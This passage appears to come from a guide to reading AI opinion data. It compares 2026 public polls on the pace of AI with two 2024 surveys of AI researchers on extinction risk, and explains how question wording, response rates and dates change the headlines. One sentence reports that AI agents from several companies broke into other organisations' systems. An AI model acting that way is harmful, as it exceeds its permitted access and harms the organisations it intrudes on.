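| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Whether AI technology is developing too fast | 64% too fast |
| Fox News | 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | Whether the use of AI is moving too quickly | 59% too quickly |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | What companies should do about the speed of AI research | 12% stop, 43% slow down |

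Only Quinnipiac and CBS asked what companies should do. The other three pollsters asked about the pace of AI, and someone can think AI is moving too fast but oppose a slowdown for fear of losing to China. An advocate who said "Seventy-one per cent of voters want to slow AI" would therefore misreport the *Economist* poll.

Quinnipiac and CBS asked their questions about a week apart, but their totals differ by 22 percentage points. Most of the gap is in the share who wanted companies to stop, which was 30% in Quinnipiac's poll and 12% in CBS's. Quinnipiac's wording probably explains much of this, because it gave a reason for stopping and made stopping sound temporary. CBS's question did neither, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans want to slow development "but not stop it". A campaign for a pause would naturally quote Quinnipiac, and an AI company would naturally quote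 CBS. Anyone who quotes either poll should include the question.

The choice of question also affects how divided the parties look. In the AP-NORC poll reported in Labow (2026), *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans held that view, but similar shares of both parties wanted the government to keep AI under human control. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, titled one chapter of *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), its report on a June poll, "Partisan differences are negligible". That may be fair for the policies in the poll, but it isn't true of opinions about AI's pace. The institute did usefully ask some questions in several ways, so readers can see whether support depends on the wording.

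Fox, CBS and the *Economist* asked different questions in their polls, so comparing the results does not show whether the extinction warnings of September changed people's minds. A campaigner could report a 12-point rise by comparing Fox's 59% in January with the *Economist*'s 71% in October, and a sceptic could report a fall by comparing the same 59% with CBS's 55%, taken ten days after Jacob Coxon's resignation.

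If one pollster had asked the same question in August and October, the results could have shown whether opinion had changed, but not why. Over the same months, AI agents from several companies broke into other organisations' systems, Dario Amodei called for slower development, President Trump rejected the idea, and Democrats made AI an issue in the midterm elections. Asking people whether they had heard the warnings wouldn't help either, since those who follow AI news closely may have been more worried to begin with. To isolate the warnings' effect, researchers would need to show them to a randomly chosen group and not to others, as Hoes and Gilardi did with their headlines.

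## Checking a claim: two opposite headlines from surveys taken in 2024

Surveys of experts, like polls of the public, can seem to contradict each other because they ask different questions. Two surveys of AI researchers, both taken in 2024 and published in 2026, are an example. The fourth ESPAI produced the claim that over half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of human extinction or disempowerment. A survey by University College London produced the claim that only 3% of AI researchers prioritise existential risk. Both claims come from real results, so a campaigner could quote the first and a company lobbyist the second.

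### From the headline to the question

Alexander made the first claim on 15 October 2026, while arguing that warnings about AI are not marketing. He wrote that ESPAI had surveyed 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, and linked to AI Impacts' report from the month before. He described the outcome in ESPAI's usual wording, which covers disempowerment as well as extinction.

In 2023 AI Impacts used those words in three different questions, and Alexander's sentence doesn't show which one his figure comes from. If more than half of a group answer 10% or more, their median answer must be at least 10%. Only the question about human inability to control AI had a median that high in 2023, with 51% answering 10% or more. The general question's median was 5%. So if "over half" comes from the control question, opinion may have barely changed in a year, but if it comes from the general question, the median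 at least doubled.

The figure probably also rests on fewer than 1,580 answers. In 2023, about half of the respondents saw the general question and about a quarter saw each of the others. The same split in 2024 would have given roughly 750 answers to the general question, or 380 to the one about control. With 380 answers, chance could move the result five percentage points either way. Anyone quoting "over half" should take the exact question, percentage and number of answers from AI Impacts' report, not from Alexander's summary.

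The second claim comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), in which O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They classified 3.4% of the answers as "existential risk".

The same person could support both headlines. Suppose a researcher sees a 10% chance that AI will destroy humanity in the next few centuries, but is nearly certain that fake videos will distort the next election. She would count towards "over half" in ESPAI and towards misinformation in the London survey. A colleague who gives extinction only a 1% chance, but thinks it would be far worse than anything else, would be among the London survey's 3% but not among ESPAI's "over half".

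If both teams had questioned the same 100 researchers and got these results, at least 47 would have given a probability of 10% or more and named something other than existential risk as their main worry.

### The people invited and the people who answered

But the two teams surveyed different groups. AI Impacts invites people who have published at leading AI venues. The London team looked for authors on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before peer review. The team listed 165,226 people who had posted in four AI-related categories between January 2020 and February 2024, then emailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random. The list included scientists who use AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. Its survey was only in English, and the team didn't pay participants.

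| Stage of the London survey | People | Share of those invited |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | 99,516 | 100% |
| Started | 7,595 | 7.6% |
| Completed | 5,318 | 5.3% |
| Included in the analysis | 4,260 | 4.3% |
| Answered the open question | 3,718 | 3.7% |

The 7.6% response rate that O'Donovan and colleagues report counts everyone who started the survey, but only 5.3% completed it. The team then left out 1,058 completed surveys, a fifth of the total, presumably because those respondents hadn't ticked the consent box, the only reason the paper mentions. Another 542 people left the open question blank. The 3.4% therefore represents about 126 people.

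In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts contrasts the London survey's "4%" response rate with the 15% of its own 2023 survey. This comparison is unfair because the 4% counts only people included in the final analysis, while the 15% counts everyone who answered at least one question. The rates for reaching the end of the survey were 5.3% and 14%. AI Impacts also excluded bounced addresses from its total, which the London team doesn't appear to have done. AI Impacts still had a much higher response rate, but it was less than three times the London survey's rather than almost four times.

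AI Impacts' 2024 survey seems to have had a lower response rate. AI Impacts says it contacted "tens of thousands" of people that year. If it contacted 20,000, then 1,580 respondents would be a response rate of about 8%, and if it contacted more, the rate would be even lower. The advantage AI Impacts claims over the London team therefore applies mostly to its 2023 survey.

Neither rate shows which way the answers are biased. O'Donovan and colleagues accept that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to reply. Unlike AI Impacts in 2023, they don't compare the people who replied with those who didn't.

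The two groups also differ in ways that could slightly affect the results. Women made up 18% of the London respondents but around a tenth of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023. In the AI Impacts survey, women generally expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, than men. In the London survey, 8% of women and 4% of men named bias as their main worry. But no plausible difference in who was surveyed could explain the gap between "over half" and 3%, so most of it must come from the questions.

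### The answers around the 3%

One member of the London team, Ananya Karanam, did most of the work of sorting the 3,718 answers by hand, after software had proved unhelpful. The team ended up with 51 categories and could put one answer in as many as three of them. These are some of the categories that matter most for the headline:

| Category | Share of answers | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% | People deliberately using AI to do harm |
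| Misuse | 9.9% | Incorrect or inappropriate use |
| Misinformation | 8.8% | AI spreading false or misleading content |
| Jobs | 7.1% | AI replacing workers |
| Hype | 5.1% | Exaggerated claims about AI |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | Keeping AI in line with human values and under control |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | Advanced AI causing catastrophic or irreversible harm |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% | The development of superintelligent or sentient systems |
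| Safety | 1.6% | Unspecified fears that AI is unsafe |
| Nothing | 1.4% | No worries about AI |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% | People losing agency or meaning because of automation |

The headline figure leaves out the 4.0% who wrote about alignment and control, although losing control of AI is one of the main ways it might cause a catastrophe. It also leaves out disempowerment, which ESPAI's question included. The three categories add up to 8.4%. Some answers may be in more than one category, so the share who mentioned at least one is between 4.0% and 8.4%. Including "advanced AI" and "safety" would raise the upper limit to 12%.

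These larger totals do not measure how many researchers fear extinction most. The example O'Donovan and colleagues give of an answer on alignment describes people using AI for important decisions without knowing whether it shares their interests, and the respondent may have been thinking of hospitals or courts. "Disempowerment" is also a milder idea here than in ESPAI. However, O'Donovan and colleagues do combine related categories elsewhere, reporting that nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. They give no similar total for fears about advanced AI, so readers see worries about AI escaping control only as separate categories.

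A question that allows only one main worry will produce a low figure for almost everything. In the same survey, when respondents could tick as many harms as they liked from a list, the use of data without consent was one of the three most common choices. But only 4.0% named privacy as their main worry, and only 1.1% named the data used to train AI. These low figures are not evidence that researchers don't care what happens to people's data.

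Alexander says "over half" but doesn't tell his readers whether most of the remaining respondents, who gave less than 10%, said 5% or 0%.

### The argument about method

O'Donovan and colleagues sharply criticise ESPAI. They write that AI Impacts, the organisation behind the survey, treats researchers as if they had special access to the future, and that asking experts for a probability "sheds very little light on diversity or uncertainty". They also object that respondents have to accept the surveyors' idea of what the risk is, and note that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. They add that sociologists of technology have found that the people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than people one step removed.

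The complaint about diversity applies more to headlines than to ESPAI itself, since AI Impacts publishes the full spread of answers. The London team's own question didn't measure uncertainty, because people can name their biggest worry without saying how sure they are that it will happen.

The complaint about framing is stronger, because when people type a number on request, nobody can tell whether they firmly believe it. The London question avoids this problem, since only people who already had extinction in mind would mention it.

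AI Impacts published its reply in October 2025, five months before the London paper, so it was responding to earlier accounts of the survey. Besides criticizing the low response rate, Katja Grace objected that the London team hadn't been transparent about how it chose whom to survey and had reported no efforts to reduce bias from people not replying. The 2026 paper largely answers the objection about transparency by explaining how the team built its list. The objection about bias still stands, although the team did send two reminders.

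Grace also says that AI Impacts tests its questions by asking people to take the survey while explaining aloud what they think each question means. She responds to the suspicion that the group's affiliations attract worried researchers by saying that in 2022 she sent invitations under several logos, including MIRI's, and got similar response rates. She admits that this wasn't a careful experiment. She defends asking for probabilities at all by arguing that every policy rests on somebody's guess anyway.

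Each team's interests influenced what it asked. AI Impacts wants to know about extreme outcomes. The London team writes that it began with an interest in making AI research more democratic, and it asked about responsibility, training data and public involvement. These interests help explain why the two teams emphasise such different results, but they are no reason to dismiss either survey.

ESPAI can show how many researchers consider a catastrophe possible enough to matter, and AI Impacts can track changes over time by repeating the questions. It can't show whether researchers think about catastrophe unprompted. The London survey can show what comes to mind first, including worries such as hype that a survey about catastrophe might leave out, but not how likely respondents think extinction is or how many would have named it second.

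The results are still in some tension, because a person who sincerely believed that AI had a 10% chance of ending humanity might be expected to worry about that more than about misinformation. One explanation is that many people worry most about harms that are close or already happening, and ESPAI's general question has no deadline. Another is that some respondents may not firmly believe their 10% estimate. The London result is modest evidence for the second explanation, and a good reason not to describe "over half" of researchers as living in fear.

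The London respondents' optimism doesn't contradict ESPAI either. 87% of them thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, but they could still have thought the risks were high. O'Donovan and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 2,352 AI scientists in which the largest group, 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits.

### From "3%" to "not worried"

The abstract of the London paper says that only 3% "prioritise" existential risks, which is fair as a description of respondents' main worry. The headline of Karanam's own article for Responsible AI UK goes further and suggests that AI researchers aren't "concerned" about the existential threat. But researchers who worry most about something else can still be concerned about it. Later in the article, Karanam acknowledges that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story" and that a larger group worried about control or alignment.

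Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (April 2026) made the claim even stronger in its title. The subtitle accurately describes existential risk as almost nobody's "top concern". But the article calls the respondents the people "actually building the systems", although 77% of them worked at universities or research organisations and some only studied AI's effects.

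The survey contradicts the idea that researchers are not worried about AI. Only 1.4% of answers to the open question expressed no concern. Tech Brew (2025), covering the first results, reported that four in ten respondents opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29% supported it.

O'Donovan and colleagues also overreach when they conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than potential superintelligence. In the same survey, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed. The survey didn't define AGI, so respondents may have understood the term differently, but many of them evidently expect more than better versions of today's software. Those who thought AGI inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% versus 1%), but also more likely to want AI developed as fast as possible. Expecting AGI therefore doesn't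 clearly separate worried researchers from enthusiastic ones.

Someone who wants to reassure the public can still fairly cite this survey. More researchers named hype as their main worry than named existential risk, so a campaigner who tells the public that AI researchers worry most about extinction is wrong.

### From 2024 to "probably higher"

Alexander says that the ESPAI answers date from 2024 and adds that "current numbers would probably be higher". This is plausible, because AI improved greatly over the next two years, several forecasters moved their predicted dates earlier, and well-known researchers gave new warnings. The survey that Sandle reported three weeks later doesn't confirm his guess, because its published summary is about slowing AI development and includes no probability of extinction.

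ESPAI's past results give a reason for doubt. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, even though AI changed greatly over those years. Between 2022 and 2023, the share of researchers who gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance fell, although researchers had come to expect human-level AI much sooner.

Alexander's guess is reasonable, and he labels it as a guess. But it comes directly after two survey results, so someone repeating his argument could easily turn it into "over half of AI researchers, and rising". Only a newer survey with the same questions could support that claim.

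The 3% figure is just as old. The London team collected its answers between 20 June and 22 July 2024, but the paper came out in March 2026, and Intelligibberish reported the result in the present tense a month later. A communicator who argues that events since 2024 have made researchers more worried about extinction should apply that argument to both surveys, because the share who name extinction as their main worry may have risen too.

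### A fair summary

Two sentences are enough to report both results:

In one 2024 survey, over half of the AI researchers who answered put the chance of AI causing human extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10% or more. Another 2024 survey asked researchers for their single biggest worry about AI. The most common answer was malicious use, at 11%, while 4% named alignment or control and 3% named existential risk.

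The same steps work for any headline about what AI experts believe:

1. Find the original report and copy the figure from there.
2. Read the exact question. Check whether people were giving a probability, choosing a main worry or supporting a policy, and note the outcome and any deadline.
3. Find out how many people the organisers invited, how many finished and how many answered this particular question.
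4. Look at the other answers, including closely related categories and the opposite end of the range.
5. Use the date when people answered, not the date of publication.
6. Rewrite the headline to include who answered, what they were asked and when, and remove any word that the question doesn't support.
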